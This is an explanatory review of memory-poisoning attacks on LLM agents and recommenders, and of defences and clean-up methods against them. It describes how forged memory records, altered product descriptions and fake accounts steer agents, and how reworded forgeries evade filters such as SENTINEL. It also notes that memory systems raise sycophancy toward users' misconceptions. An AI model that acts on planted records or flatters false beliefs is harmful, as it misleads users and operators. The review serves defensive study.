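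*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared assistants that use a memory system with assistants that read the earlier conversation. The researchers used existing sets of questions with known answers to generate conversations in which a user reveals a misconception over several turns. The memory systems made sycophancy worse across the three systems and five LLMs tested. Much of the increase came from the extraction step, in which software reduces a conversation to short facts. This may be because extraction keeps what the user believes and drops the context that cast doubt on it.

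The misconceptions in that test were the users' own. But an assistant that stores a planted preference as the user's has no obvious way to tell it from a real one. Microsoft warns that assistants treat planted instructions as legitimate preferences, and in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, assistants often acted on planted preferences.

The planted item can also be an image. *Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack in which a user uploads altered photos, such as pictures of a room. The recommender stores them, retrieves them when it later plans a purchase or a service, and drifts towards the products the adversary wants to sell.

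### Products with memories

Some experimental recommenders keep a plain-language memory for every user and every product. In AgentCF, the system behind most of the tests below, an LLM predicts what a user will choose, compares its prediction with the user's real choice, and uses the result to rewrite both the user's and the product's memories. For example, it might add to a CD's memory that lovers of slow jazz bought it, then read this when considering the CD for someone else. AgentCF is therefore designed to store a user's acceptance of a product as evidence for later recommendations.

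*Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called DrunkAgent on AgentCF and two extensions of it: AgentRAG, which also retrieves a user's older preferences, and AgentSEQ, which also reads the memories of products the user chose before. The adversary is a seller who can change only the description of one product. The attack makes the product appealing to the LLM and tries to stop the product's memory from changing as users interact with it. It relies on persistence rather than amplification, protecting a favourable first entry by blocking the feedback that might correct it.

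The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, and data from three Amazon categories with about 100 users each. For every user, the recommender ranked the promoted product against nine others. The table shows the share of users for whom that product ranked first, before and after the attack.

| Recommender | CDs | Office products | Musical instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCF | 5.1% → 40.4% | 3.1% → 24.5% | 4.1% → 22.7% |
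| AgentRAG | 5.1% → 31.3% | 5.1% → 18.4% | 2.1% → 13.4% |
| AgentSEQ | 4.0% → 49.5% | 3.1% → 14.3% | 1.0% → 14.4% |

A random order would put the product first for 10% of users. The attack took an unpopular product from below that level to above it, though by less than five percentage points in three cases. The product also tended to rank either first or outside the top three. With AgentCF and CDs, it came first for 40.4% of users and in the top three for 43.4%, so it missed the top three for most users. The test doesn't follow what happens once users act on the ranking.

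### A claim that outlives its source

In *VirusCascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did follow later rounds. They ran AgentCF with 100 ordinary users and one artificial user, whose memory they had seeded with a claim containing four rare phrases. They removed the artificial user after the first round. At that point, 2% of the ordinary users had at least one of the phrases in their memories, about as many as in a run without the artificial user. By the fifth round, 38% had picked up a phrase at some point.

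The phrases also lasted, even though the LLM rewrites each user's memory every round. One round after a phrase first appeared in a user's memory, it was still there in 78% of cases, and the share was about the same two and three rounds later.

Hao and colleagues grouped the users by their distance from the artificial user to see how the claim spread. The claim ended up in the memories of 34% of users who had a product in common with the artificial user, 26% of those who had none in common but were linked to it through another user, and 7% of the rest. In a comparison run with the same interactions but without the claim, no user acquired the claim.

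This is better evidence of copying than the tests in *Zombie Agents*, where the attacker's page stayed online and could keep supplying new copies. Here the source was gone after one round, and the claim presumably reached the more distant users through records that other users had influenced. But the 38% figure probably overstates the spread of the claim, because it counts anyone who ever held a single phrase. Weighting the three groups by size suggests that about 15 of the 100 users ended with the claim in memory.

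The researchers wrote the claim directly into a user's memory, which a seller can't do, so they also tested an attack in which the seller rewrites one product's description and runs five fake accounts. GPT-4o-mini ranked 100 products for each user. Depending on the recommender, the promoted product reached the top 20 for 37% to 55% of users when the products were CDs and for 24% to 38% when they were films. A random order would put it there for about 20% of users. The main results don't include a figure for the same product without an attack, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

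Combining the new description with fake accounts worked better than using either alone. With AgentCF and CDs, the fake accounts alone got the product into the top 20 for 7% of users, the description alone for 13%, and both together for 37%. Hao and colleagues explain that the description makes the product easy for the LLM to justify, while the accounts bring that justification into records other users share.

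The effect weakened when the number of real users rose to 500 while the number of fake accounts stayed at five. It also faded over 20 rounds in which the seller did nothing more, though it remained measurable. The urn models predict such a decline when honest records keep arriving from outside the loop.

DrunkAgent did much worse in these tests than in the original study. In the tests with CDs, the product it promoted reached the top 20 for 1% of users with AgentCF, 3% with AgentSEQ and 38% with AgentRAG. The newer tests used a different LLM, ten times as many competing products and different targets, and any of these differences could explain the lower rates. The high rates in the original study may not hold for other systems.

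Much of this spread depends on product memories that all users share. Hao and colleagues note that many practical systems give memories only to users and keep product descriptions fixed, which removes one of the two channels their attack exploits. A personal assistant that keeps each user's memory separate also lacks this channel. A false preference planted by a "Summarize with AI" link would affect only the person who clicked it, unless it spread another way.

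### When every like counts twice

An assistant may also use a recommender on its owner's behalf, for example by managing a social media account. The platform then learns from what the assistant likes, and the assistant may remember its likes as well. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied this arrangement in a simulated feed. The platform gives a post $p$ the score

$$s(u,p) = \mathrm{sim}(u,p)\,\big(1 + \bar{s}(p)\big),$$

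where $\mathrm{sim}(u,p)$ is the cosine similarity between the post and the profile of user $u$, and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the post's average similarity to the last five posts the user liked.

Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and a poisoned post has 0.70. Before any likes, the ordinary post ranks higher. Now suppose the assistant has liked five posts whose average similarity is 0.95 to the poisoned post and 0.60 to the ordinary one. The poisoned post's score becomes $0.70 \times 1.95 \approx 1.37$ and the ordinary post's becomes $0.80 \times 1.60 = 1.28$, so the poisoned post now ranks higher.

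The experiment used 50 user profiles, about 2,000 ordinary posts and, for each user, 200 poisoned posts that ranged from very close to the user's interests to progressively further away. In each of 400 rounds, the platform showed the assistant ten posts drawn at random from the 100 with the highest scores. Xing and colleagues tested six LLMs as the assistant. The average round in which the poisoned posts furthest from the user's interests first filled half of the feed ranged from 179 to 247, depending on the LLM. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 poisoned posts got into the top 100 even though their similarity to the profile was too low to put them there.

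The poisoned posts didn't have to be more attractive than the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro liked 12% to 13% of the poisoned posts it saw, about the same share as for ordinary posts, and the least relevant group still filled half of its feed by about round 188. Part of this shift may come from the platform removing each post once the assistant has liked it, which moves less similar posts up even without feedback. But when the researchers gave likes more weight in the score, the less similar posts arrived sooner, as one would expect if feedback was responsible.

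The assistant's own memory could strengthen or weaken the loop. In one test, the researchers showed the assistant the posts it had recently liked. Poisoned posts took over sooner when they told it to favour similar posts. Telling it to look for variety delayed the takeover and let in far fewer poisoned posts through the likes. These instructions mattered more than the number of liked posts the assistant could see. An OpenClaw agent that the researchers restarted every round, so it had no memory of earlier rounds, also ended up with a large share of poisoned posts because the platform kept the history of its likes.

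The score formula limits how far the feed can drift. Likes can at most double a post's score, while the profile stays fixed. If the last ordinary post to make the top 100 has a similarity of $\sigma_\star$ to the profile, the theory gives

$$\sigma_{\min} = \frac{\sigma_\star}{2 - \sigma_\star^2}$$

as the lowest similarity at which likes can keep a poisoned post in the feed. For $\sigma_\star = 0.80$, this is about 0.59. An assistant that rewrote the user's profile to match what the user had accepted would move the profile as well, and this limit would no longer hold the feed near the user's original interests.

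All the "users" in this experiment were LLMs. The closest evidence on whether people would accept the recommendations comes from the Music Lab, where rank and download counts influenced which songs people listened to but, in the analysis by Krumme and colleagues, not whether they then downloaded them. If people treat an assistant's suggestions the same way, a false preference would increase attention to Norvik's lamps more than it increased purchases. A cycle that stored only purchases would then be weaker than one that stored every click. However, people may trust a personal assistant more than a list of songs, which the Music Lab did not test.

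### Recommendations that become sources

A false preference in one user's private memory can spread through what the assistant writes. Suppose a blogger's assistant has stored the note about Norvik. The blogger asks it to draft a guide to desk lamps and publishes the result, which lists Norvik first. A search engine indexes the guide, and a stranger's assistant, whose memory contains nothing false, retrieves it and recommends Norvik. Some of that assistant's answers then end up on new web pages.

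The loop gain here is the average number of new pages that one such page causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that assistants retrieve the guide for 900 answers, one answer in 500 leads to a new page, and half of those pages keep the recommendation. The loop gain is 0.9, so new pages eventually stop appearing. If search systems favoured machine-written pages enough to retrieve the guide for 20% more answers, the loop gain would be 1.08 and the number of pages would tend to grow.

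Some search systems do seem to prefer machine-written text. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs may Dominate Information Access*, had LLMs rewrite human-written documents without changing their meaning, then put both versions in the same collection. Search systems based on neural networks tended to rank the machine-written versions higher. *Spiral of Silence* (2024) simulated a repeated cycle in which LLMs answer questions from retrieved documents and their answers are added to the collection for the next round. Machine-written text consistently ranked above human-written text.

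*Perplexity Trap* (2025) offers an explanation. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text, and many neural search systems give higher scores to low-perplexity text, which LLMs tend to produce. Rewritten text doesn't always have lower perplexity, though. In the tests by Hao and colleagues, the rewritten film description had a perplexity of 39, compared with an average of 73 for the originals, but the rewritten CD description had a perplexity of 32, slightly above the originals' average of 29.

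A preference for machine-written text helps accurate and false machine-written guides equally so, as in the Pólya urn, it doesn't by itself raise the false claim's share among machine-written pages. But it would push down reviews by people who had used the lamps, which are the evidence from outside the loop that could correct the claim. The prompts Microsoft found could have a more direct effect, because several asked the assistant to use the site of the company behind the prompt as a source for future citations. It is still conjecture that any planted recommendation has travelled from a memory to a web page and then into another assistant's answer.

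## Which memory rules weaken the loop, and which strengthen it?

Loop gain is the product of four factors, so cutting any one of them reduces the gain by the same proportion. If a false note causes 1.2 new poisoned records on average, cutting one factor by slightly more than a sixth brings the gain below 1. An operator can change what the agent stores, what its search returns, how much it trusts what it reads, or how long it keeps a record. Each choice also affects legitimate records, and some rules that operators adopt for ordinary reasons raise the gain. Most tests of defences measure whether an attack succeeds, not the loop gain, so a rule's effect on the gain usually has to be inferred from the factor it changes.

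### Admission to memory

An admission filter checks each record before the system stores it. It can block both the adversary's original record and later records derived from it that a misled agent tries to store. Unlike the strict filter that Xiong and colleagues tested, a deployed filter usually has to rely on the record itself.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents both an attack and a filter against it. The attack, FARMA, forges records of the agent's own past reasoning. For example, a hospital agent must validate patient data before importing it, and a forged record claims that the validation is already done. The record gives no instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands lets it through. The adversary can write to the memory directly, perhaps through a compromised plug-in. In the tests, the adversary planted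 three forged records and then added more over ten rounds, citing the earlier ones as precedent.

The filter, SENTINEL, has five layers. The first four check for suspicious words and patterns and assess each record by its declared source. The fifth, the Reasoning Guard, combines five warning signs into a score and rejects the record if the score exceeds 0.5. One warning sign is a claim that the record is based on more past cases than the memory contains.

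SENTINEL reduced the attack's success rate on the hospital agent from 100% to 0% with each of three LLMs. The rate fell from 52% to 6% for a question-answering agent and from 48% to 0% for a shopping agent. When the Reasoning Guard was removed, the attack on the hospital agent succeeded every time, while removing any other layer made no difference. The filter takes less than a millisecond per record. It rejected none of 326 legitimate records, but its true false rejection rate could still be as high as about 1%.

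Karamchandani and colleagues acknowledge that the Reasoning Guard gave little protection when an adversary who knew its patterns reworded the records. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, built their own copy of SENTINEL and found the same. The copy stopped the basic attack in all 540 trials, but with GPT-4o, reworded records succeeded in 300 of 300 trials with the filter and 295 of 300 without it. A more capable LLM is not necessarily safer against reworded records. They succeeded only 44% of the time with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with or without the filter, perhaps because it often failed to infer what they implied.

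Rahman and Kim also found that SENTINEL prevented the agent from using its genuine records in about a third of cases in their main test, and in half of cases in a smaller one. These rates are much higher than the 0 of 326 reported earlier, probably because of the choice of records. Rahman and Kim used three styles of genuine record, and SENTINEL rejected the one worded like an audit log. The one-third rate therefore reflects a test in which one style in three read like a forgery, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. Telling genuine records from forgeries is still difficult, because a true record of a completed check and a false one can use the same words.

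A filter can't detect some harmful records because they look harmless when they are stored. *MemPoison* (2026) separates records that are visibly harmful at once from those that become harmful only in combination with others or in certain later situations. Suppose one note says that the company has approved Norvik, and another says that approved suppliers need no price comparison. Each looks reasonable, and a filter strict enough to reject both would reject many honest notes. Filtering at admission is at least fast. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that its check takes about 2 milliseconds and runs once per record, whereas a check on retrieved records has to run on every request.

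An agent can also weaken its own filter by rewriting outside text as its own summary. SENTINEL labels records from the agent as trusted and records from tools or outside sources as partly suspect. If the office agent reads the altered page about Norvik and stores a summary under its own name, the page's lower trust rating is lost. In the FARMA tests, forged records with the agent's name on them passed the source check, but the adversary chose that label, so we can only infer that ordinary summarising does the same damage. However, rewriting also made the attack in *Zombie Agents* succeed much less often.

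The system could instead pass the source label on, so that a summary of an outside page is still labeled as an outside record. SENTINEL's settings admit records that come directly from a tool but are meant to reject anything that becomes more suspect as it passes from record to record. If applied consistently, such a rule could stop the agent from storing most lessons it draws from outside material.

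Storing retrieved memories again can raise the loop gain much further. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.5, a note lasts for 50 tasks and each task has a 10% chance of retrieving it. If the agent saves its entire context after each task, every retrieval produces a copy, whether or not the agent believed the note. The gain becomes

$$50 \times 0.10 = 5.$$

This tenfold rise is an inference from the formula, because MemoryDojo left retrieved memories out of new records. Leaving out retrieved text loses little information, since that text is already in memory. The rule fails if the agent repeats the false claim in its answer and the system stores the answer.

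### Retrieval

A record that rarely reaches the agent leads to few later records based on it. Ordinary use can keep poison from the agent without a special rule, as when harmless conversations displaced it from A-MEM's search results. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, adds a deliberate check on how records entered memory. It first flags a group of retrieved records if they share a writer, arrived in a burst or came from a similar context. An LLM judges only the borderline groups.

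MemShield raised the median share of poisoning detected from 30% to 100% across 12 attacks and 48 combinations of LLM, search method and dataset, with 68% fewer calls to the LLM judge. Its statistical bound on false alarms is about 8%. At that rate, it would flag about four tasks a day for an agent that did 50 clean ones. The check is suited to catching an adversary who plants several records at once. Descendants of those records could escape it, because the agent writes them itself during real tasks, sometimes weeks apart, just as it writes honest records.

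A simpler rule limits how many records from one source a search may return. With a limit of one, extra copies of the Norvik claim no longer take up extra places in the results. If the copies all match the same requests, they share the exposure that one record would have had, so their number can grow steadily but not exponentially. These benefits are inferred from the model of loop gain, not measured in a test.

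The limit also restricts good sources. If the finance department has written 40 accurate notes about suppliers, the agent retrieves only one at a time. An adversary can get around the limit by controlling several websites or accounts. The system must trace each descendant to its original source. If it lists the agent as the source of everything the agent wrote, a limit of one would exclude nearly all of the agent's experience. Exempting the agent's own records would avoid this but would let the descendants through.

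### Influence on action

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to stop a poisoned record from influencing the agent after the search has returned it. It compares the reasoning that different records lead to.

1. The search returns several records, four by default. The LLM reasons about the request separately with each one.
2. The software reduces each piece of reasoning to a chain of things and the relations between them.
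3. It measures how far each chain departs from the others and discards the records whose chains depart too far.
4. It stores the rejected chains as "lessons" in a separate memory. Before acting, the agent checks whether its plan resembles one of them, and if so revises the plan.

A-MemGuard cut the success rate of one attack on EHRAgent from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the LLM and the search method. For another attack, which planted records through ordinary questions, the rate fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama-3.1-8B, both now old models. Accuracy on harmless tasks rose by up to 14 percentage points in four of eight settings and fell by up to 12 in the other four. The method also needs a separate round of reasoning for every retrieved record.

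In one EHRAgent setting, the lessons improved security only slightly. Removing them raised the attack's success rate from 36% to 41%, but it lowered accuracy on harmless tasks from 64% to 38%.

In the same setting, raising the number of records compared from two to eight cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 4%. Most of the EHRAgent percentages correspond to counts out of 47, so 4% probably means two successes.

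As in the urn that copied the majority colour, a vote protects the agent only while poison is a minority, and a larger vote makes whichever side is ahead more likely to win. If each retrieved record independently has a 20% chance of being poisoned, poisoned records win 5.8% of five-record votes and 2.0% of nine-record votes. If the chance is 60%, they win 68% and 73%. Wei and colleagues assume that most of the memory is benign.

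Karamchandani and colleagues designed FARMA to break that assumption. Once consistent false records fill the store, they become the consensus, so the check has no basis for rejecting them. A-MemGuard did not protect the hospital agent, even when an LLM acted as the judge. The attack on the question-answering agent succeeded in 46% of trials with A-MemGuard and 52% without it. On the shopping agent, it succeeded in 38% with A-MemGuard and 48% without it. With 50 trials in each setting, chance could explain both differences.

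The comparison runs, which had no attack, started from an empty memory, so the forged records probably competed with few legitimate records, if any. The tests therefore show that a consensus check fails when most records are false, but not how many false records it takes to defeat the check. The adversary also wrote every false record, including those that appeared to confirm others. An agent's own write-back could produce the same kind of majority, as the Norvik example shows.

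### Three votes from one source

Suppose the office agent has to buy chairs and retrieves five records. Halden is a competing supplier.

| Retrieved record | Favours | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Note that Norvik is the preferred supplier | Norvik | The altered web page |
| Record of the envelope order | Norvik | The same page, through the note |
| Record of the toner order | Norvik | The same page, through the note |
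| Price comparison in which Halden was cheaper | Halden | The finance department |
| Message praising Halden's last chairs | Halden | The office manager |

Norvik wins by three votes to two. If the agent counts sources instead of records, Halden wins by two to one.

Suppose the two suppliers are equally likely to be the better choice beforehand, and each independent source is right 70% of the time. If all five records were independent, with three favoring Norvik and two favoring Halden, two on each side would cancel out, leaving a 70% probability that Norvik is the better choice. If Norvik has only one independent source and Halden has two, that probability is 30%.

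The agent has to trace the source of each claim, not just of each record. The toner order's only support for the claim that Norvik is preferred comes from the original note, but the order may also contain a new observation that the toner arrived on time, which would be lost if the agent discarded the whole record. Counting sources also fails when an adversary controls three websites, or when two honest websites repeat the same press release and nothing in the memory shows the connection. The rule depends on provenance records, which an operator would also need to clean up after an attack.

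A-MemGuard could make this case worse. If it treated the three Norvik records as the consensus, it might reject the reasoning that led to Halden and store it as a lesson. Even after an operator deleted the three false records, that lesson could steer the agent away from Halden. This is an inference from A-MemGuard's design, which stores lessons in a separate memory.

An agent may also treat repetition as confirmation without holding a formal vote, though the evidence for this is indirect. The link between descendants and stronger effects in MemoryDojo is consistent with it but doesn't establish it. Karamchandani and colleagues say their first three forged records were unreliable on their own, and they added the others partly to create an apparent track record.

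Rahman and Kim use a separate log instead of voting. It records the safety checks that the agent has actually carried out, and only trusted code can write to it. The agent may skip a check that its memory lists as complete only if the log also has a record of it. In their tests with three LLMs and three kinds of task, no attack succeeded and the log never blocked a legitimate decision to skip a check. Consulting a log of 1,000 entries took about 1.5 milliseconds. Always repeating the check was equally safe but saved no work. Cryptographic signatures gave almost no protection, because the compromised plug-in had permission to write and so could sign its false records.

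Rahman and Kim ran these tests on their own system, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. The log protects only the decisions an operator has connected to it. It can confirm that an action took place, but not that the action was sensible. In the Norvik case, it would correctly confirm that the agent had bought envelopes and toner there.

### How the defences did in other researchers' tests

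*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences against ways of distorting what an agent learns from experience. Some of these distortions use only genuine experiences. The table shows how often the distorted memory led to the unwanted behaviour, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as a share of the questions that the agent answered as intended both without memory and with a normally formed memory. Task Shield is a defence against prompt injection, and the A-MemGuard column shows results for the researchers' adaptation of that system.

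| What changes | No defence | Task Shield | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False content goes straight into memory | 31.7% | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| Fabricated experiences replace some genuine ones | 66.2% | 60.7% | 63.9% |
| Genuine experiences suggest a rule applies too widely | 70.4% | 63.8% | 66.1% |
| The system keeps a different selection of genuine experiences | 68.9% | 63.6% | 69.9% |
| The system merges the same experiences in a different order | 56.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |

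A-MemGuard lowered the average by about 8 points, almost entirely because of its effect on merging order. The other three defences (a keyword filter, a sanitising step and an LLM judge) lowered it by 1.3 points or less. A-MemGuard caused errors on only 2.4% of the questions the undefended agent had answered correctly, and Task Shield on only 1.2%.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, got much better results from A-MemGuard. They ran three attacks on three sets of agent tasks, including adapted versions of MemoryGraft and of the sleeper attack that Pulipaka and colleagues studied. Their own system, ExpGuard, checks each record after retrieval and predicts whether using it will help an attack or make the task fail. An LLM rewrites risky records, and ExpGuard withholds any that remain risky. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the nine combinations of attack and task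 set, with the average extra time per task.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Agent completed its task | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45–72% | 19–44% | none |
| PIGuard, a prompt-injection classifier | 17–64% | 26–64% | 0.7 s |
| OWASP Agent Memory Guard | 16–56% | 30–60% | 1.7 s |
| LLM that audits and rewrites records | 15–39% | 45–68% | 24.3 s |
| A-MemGuard | 11–29% | 54–65% | 13.2 s |
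| ExpGuard | 9–27% | 60–71% | 9.7 s |

The two studies' results probably differ partly because the agents have different records to compare. In attacks like MemoryGraft, a few bad records sit among sound ones, which suits a consensus check. Most of the distortions that Pan and colleagues tested alter the experience from which the memory is built, so there may be no sound majority to compare against. The studies also used different tasks and implementations. The A-MemGuard figures come from an outside team, whereas ExpGuard has so far been tested only by its developers.

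ExpGuard tries to repair records before withholding them because many of the records it flags are harmless. In separate tests, it found 69% to 76% of risky records at a setting that also flagged 10% of harmless ones. If 100 out of 1,000 records were risky, it would flag about 72 of them, along with 90 harmless records. More than half of the flagged records would be harmless, so deleting every flagged record would waste useful experience.

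Chen, Pan and colleagues also varied how much predicted risk ExpGuard would accept. At the strictest setting, it withheld every record, so no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 11% to 13% of its tasks. At the setting where the agent completed the most tasks, it finished 64% to 67% of them, but attacks succeeded in 13% to 19% of cases. In these tests, stopping every attack therefore meant giving up most of the tasks the agent could complete with its memory.

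### Time in storage

Deleting records after a fixed time limits how many descendants each one can produce. In the example with a loop gain of 1.2, shortening a note's lifetime from 50 tasks to 41 brings the gain just below 1, if nothing else changes. Unpoisoned records expire too, so the agent has to relearn some things. Anti-Persistence applies the strictest version of this rule to derived guidance, which the agent discards after one use.

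Expiry works less well if every descendant gets a new expiry date. The original Norvik note might expire on schedule, but an order record written the day before would carry the claim for another 50 tasks. If descendants inherited the original's expiry date, the note and all its descendants would disappear within 50 tasks of the first note, whatever the loop gain. But if the rule applied to whole records, it would also delete any true observations in them, such as a delivery time.

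Some systems instead apply time decay to the search ranking, so that newer records rank higher. This lowers the old note but may raise the newest record derived from it above last year's price comparison. A rule that weakens persistence can therefore help propagation. These conclusions about time decay follow from the model and have not been measured.

Keeping records because the agent often retrieves them can lengthen a poisoned record's life dramatically. Suppose the system deletes a record only after 50 tasks in a row without retrieving it. For a record with a chance $p$ of retrieval in each task, the average wait for such a gap is

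$$T = \frac{1-(1-p)^{50}}{p\,(1-p)^{50}}.$$

With $p = 0.10$, as for the Norvik note, this is about 1,930 tasks. An honest but specialised record with $p = 0.01$ lasts only about 65 tasks. If the other figures stayed as in the example with a gain of 0.5, the note's loop gain would rise to about 19. In practice, copies would soon compete for places and lower $p$, so this figure shows only the direction of the effect, not its likely size.

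This danger is also an inference, whereas Xiong and colleagues measured the benefit. Deleting unused records made the memory much smaller with little loss of accuracy. Unused records rarely appear in search results, so deleting them would open few places there for poisoned ones. A false record benefits mainly because frequent retrieval protects it from deletion, and an attacker can write it to match many requests.

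Pan and colleagues compared memories formed from a complete set of genuine experiences with memories formed from a selection of them meant to mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to the intended behaviour on 96% of questions with the complete set and 29% with the selection, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 94% and 48%. Part of the difference arose because the complete set also contained more evidence. The result shows that the choice of which records to keep can change behaviour even when every record is true. It does not show that keeping records based on use would produce such a harmful selection, because the researchers made the selection themselves.

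An operator could track a record's results as well as how often it is used. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, describes a system that stores a verifier's judgement with each record, along with usage statistics and links to conflicting records, and uses them to decide what to retrieve, merge or archive. On ordinary tasks, with no attack, it outperformed an earlier memory system called ReasoningBank in all 16 combinations of LLM and benchmark, by about 2 to 8 points. The system would help against a false preference such as the Norvik note only if the verifier checked more than whether the order arrived.

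## How can a system be cleaned after the poison has spread?

Deleting a poisoned record stops the agent from retrieving it, but its descendants stay in memory and can keep the false claim in use.

### One note, two orders and a summary

Suppose the false note about Norvik has influenced two orders. The memory software has since condensed the records of those orders and a message from the office manager into a buying guide. The agent has also stored 20 records unrelated to suppliers.

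| Record | Derived from | True information in it |
|---|---|---|
| Note that Norvik is the preferred supplier | The altered web page | None |
| Envelope order | The note | Delivery took two days |
| Toner order | The note | The cartridges fit the new printer |
| Manager's message | The manager | Deliveries must arrive before noon |
| Buying guide | Both orders and the message | All three facts |

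The operator discovers that the note is false and can clean the memory in several ways.

| Clean-up | Where the false claim remains | Good information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the note | Both orders and the guide | None |
| Delete the note and all its descendants | Nowhere | The delivery time and the cartridge fit |
| Restore a snapshot from before the note | Nowhere | Those two facts, the manager's message and the 20 unrelated records |

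If the operator deletes only the note, three records can restart the loop. In the earlier example with a loop gain of 1.2, a single record's line dies out about 68% of the time. If the three lines are independent, all three die out only about 31% of the time.

Restoring a snapshot requires no record of what influenced what, but the operator has to know when the poison arrived, because a snapshot taken after that point brings the poisoned note back. Lin and colleagues add that restoring a snapshot must not undo later decisions. If a user asked the agent last week to forget an address, an older snapshot must not bring it back.

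None of these methods cancels the orders or takes down the altered page. If the agent can still read the page, it may store the note again the next day.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, found that deleting only the source of a problem improved performance slightly. Their agent wrote its own skills while working on 50 command-line tasks over five rounds, and some of the skills were defective, though no attacker was involved. The success rate rose to 62.3% in round three, when the agent had 105 skills, then fell to 50.0% in round five, when it had 179. Removing eight harmful source skills regained 1.7 percentage points, while removing them and all their descendants regained 6.7. In one case, a faulty skill for the version-control program git had led to two more, and with those two still in place the agent failed four of seven git tasks.

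The 1.7-point gain is less than one task in 50, so it may be due to chance. Shang and colleagues go too far in concluding that no clean-up could recover the remaining 5.6 points. The collection only grew, so restoring the snapshot from round three would bring back the same 105 skills that had scored 62.3%. The operator would lose the 74 skills added later, but on balance those had made the agent worse.

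### Tracking where each record came from

An operator can find descendants reliably only if the system keeps track of them. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory that does this.

1. Each registered writer, such as the user or the agent, signs its records with a private key. The software rejects any retrieved record without a valid signature.
2. The software enters a fingerprint of every record in a log that it can only extend. Deleting a record adds a marker to the log, so nobody can remove part of the history unnoticed.
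3. When the agent writes a record, the software lists the records then in its context as parents. It gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence.
4. The new record takes the worst trust level of any parent whose weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$.
5. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, the software checks the records behind it. It can refuse the action if one of them descends from an untrusted outside source.

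Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content, so the rule for a new record $c$ with parents $p$ is

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p\,:\,w(p,c) > \tau} \text{trust}(p).$$

This rule covers hostile text from a web page that returns as the agent's own summary. The summary has the agent's valid signature, but it inherits the page's low trust level.

The label can still disappear over several summaries. Suppose an LLM judge gives the page a weight of 0.9 in the first summary, and each later link gets 70% of the weight before it. The weights are then 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. If the threshold is $\tau = 0.3$, the fifth summary has no parent above the threshold, so the software treats it as trusted. Giving every retrieved record a weight of 1 avoids this, but then a summary inherits distrust even from records that had no effect on it. The label also disappears if the software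 fails to list a parent. Under a stricter setting, the software refuses sensitive actions based on records without parents, but in Ouyang and Hou's analysis this also blocks a legitimate instruction that the user stored directly.

In a scripted test with three kinds of attack, all three succeeded without a defence, signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three. The script fixed the agent's behaviour, so the result mainly confirms that the rules work as designed. In 20 trials with a real LLM (GPT-5.3-Codex), the model attempted the unwanted action 25% of the time without a defence, and no such action went through with MemLineage. The 95% confidence intervals, 11–47% and 0–16%, overlap.

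Ouyang and Hou also tested six banking tasks with an agent they had set up to trust whatever its tools returned. The agent made the attacker's payment in all six tasks without a defence and in none with MemLineage. When the software only refused payments, the agent finished the user's own task in two of the six, the same as without a defence. When the software could replace the attacker's values with those from a trusted bill, the agent finished four.

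Checking a record took a median of 0.08 milliseconds, and writing one took 0.21. These times leave out the LLM judge, which needs an extra call for each new record.

MemLineage does not clean the memory. The agent can still retrieve the false note and use it in an answer, so an assistant that only recommends Norvik would probably never trigger the check. But an operator can use the links to find which records to inspect or delete.

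Deleting everything derived from a poisoned record can destroy a lot of good data. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that treats everything the LLM could see while writing a memory as a source of that memory. When the LLM summarised whole conversations, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same request erased only 3.8%. The agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-conversation summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. Operators who expect to delete records later therefore have a reason to summarise only a few turns at a time.

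### Redoing the affected work

An operator can keep the descendants that have other support and have the agent redo the rest, instead of deleting them all. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. In each case, the agent had used a memory that was poisoned, out of date, about another user or badly summarised. With the faulty memories already identified, the software followed the recorded links from them, deleted those memories, and had the LLM repeat only the affected steps that mattered for the answer.

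The table shows results with GPT-4o, an old model. "Failed again" is the share of repaired cases in which the agent got the answer wrong when given the last request again with the cleaned memory. The last column combines the two rates to show how many of the 150 cases were right both times.

| Clean-up | Repaired | Failed again | Good memories kept | LLM calls per case | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
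| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 | 33% |
| Delete the retrieved memories | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 | 19% |
| Let an LLM decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Follow the links, redo selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 | 63% |
| Follow the links, redo most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 | 78% |

Following the links gave the most correct answers at first, but letting the LLM choose what to repair led to more repairs that lasted. Redoing most of the work led to the largest number of lasting repairs, but it took about four times the resources of redoing selected steps.

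A repeated failure doesn't necessarily mean that poison survived. A fifth of the repaired cases failed again after a full reset, even though no old memory was left. Some probably failed because the agent no longer had a fact it needed.

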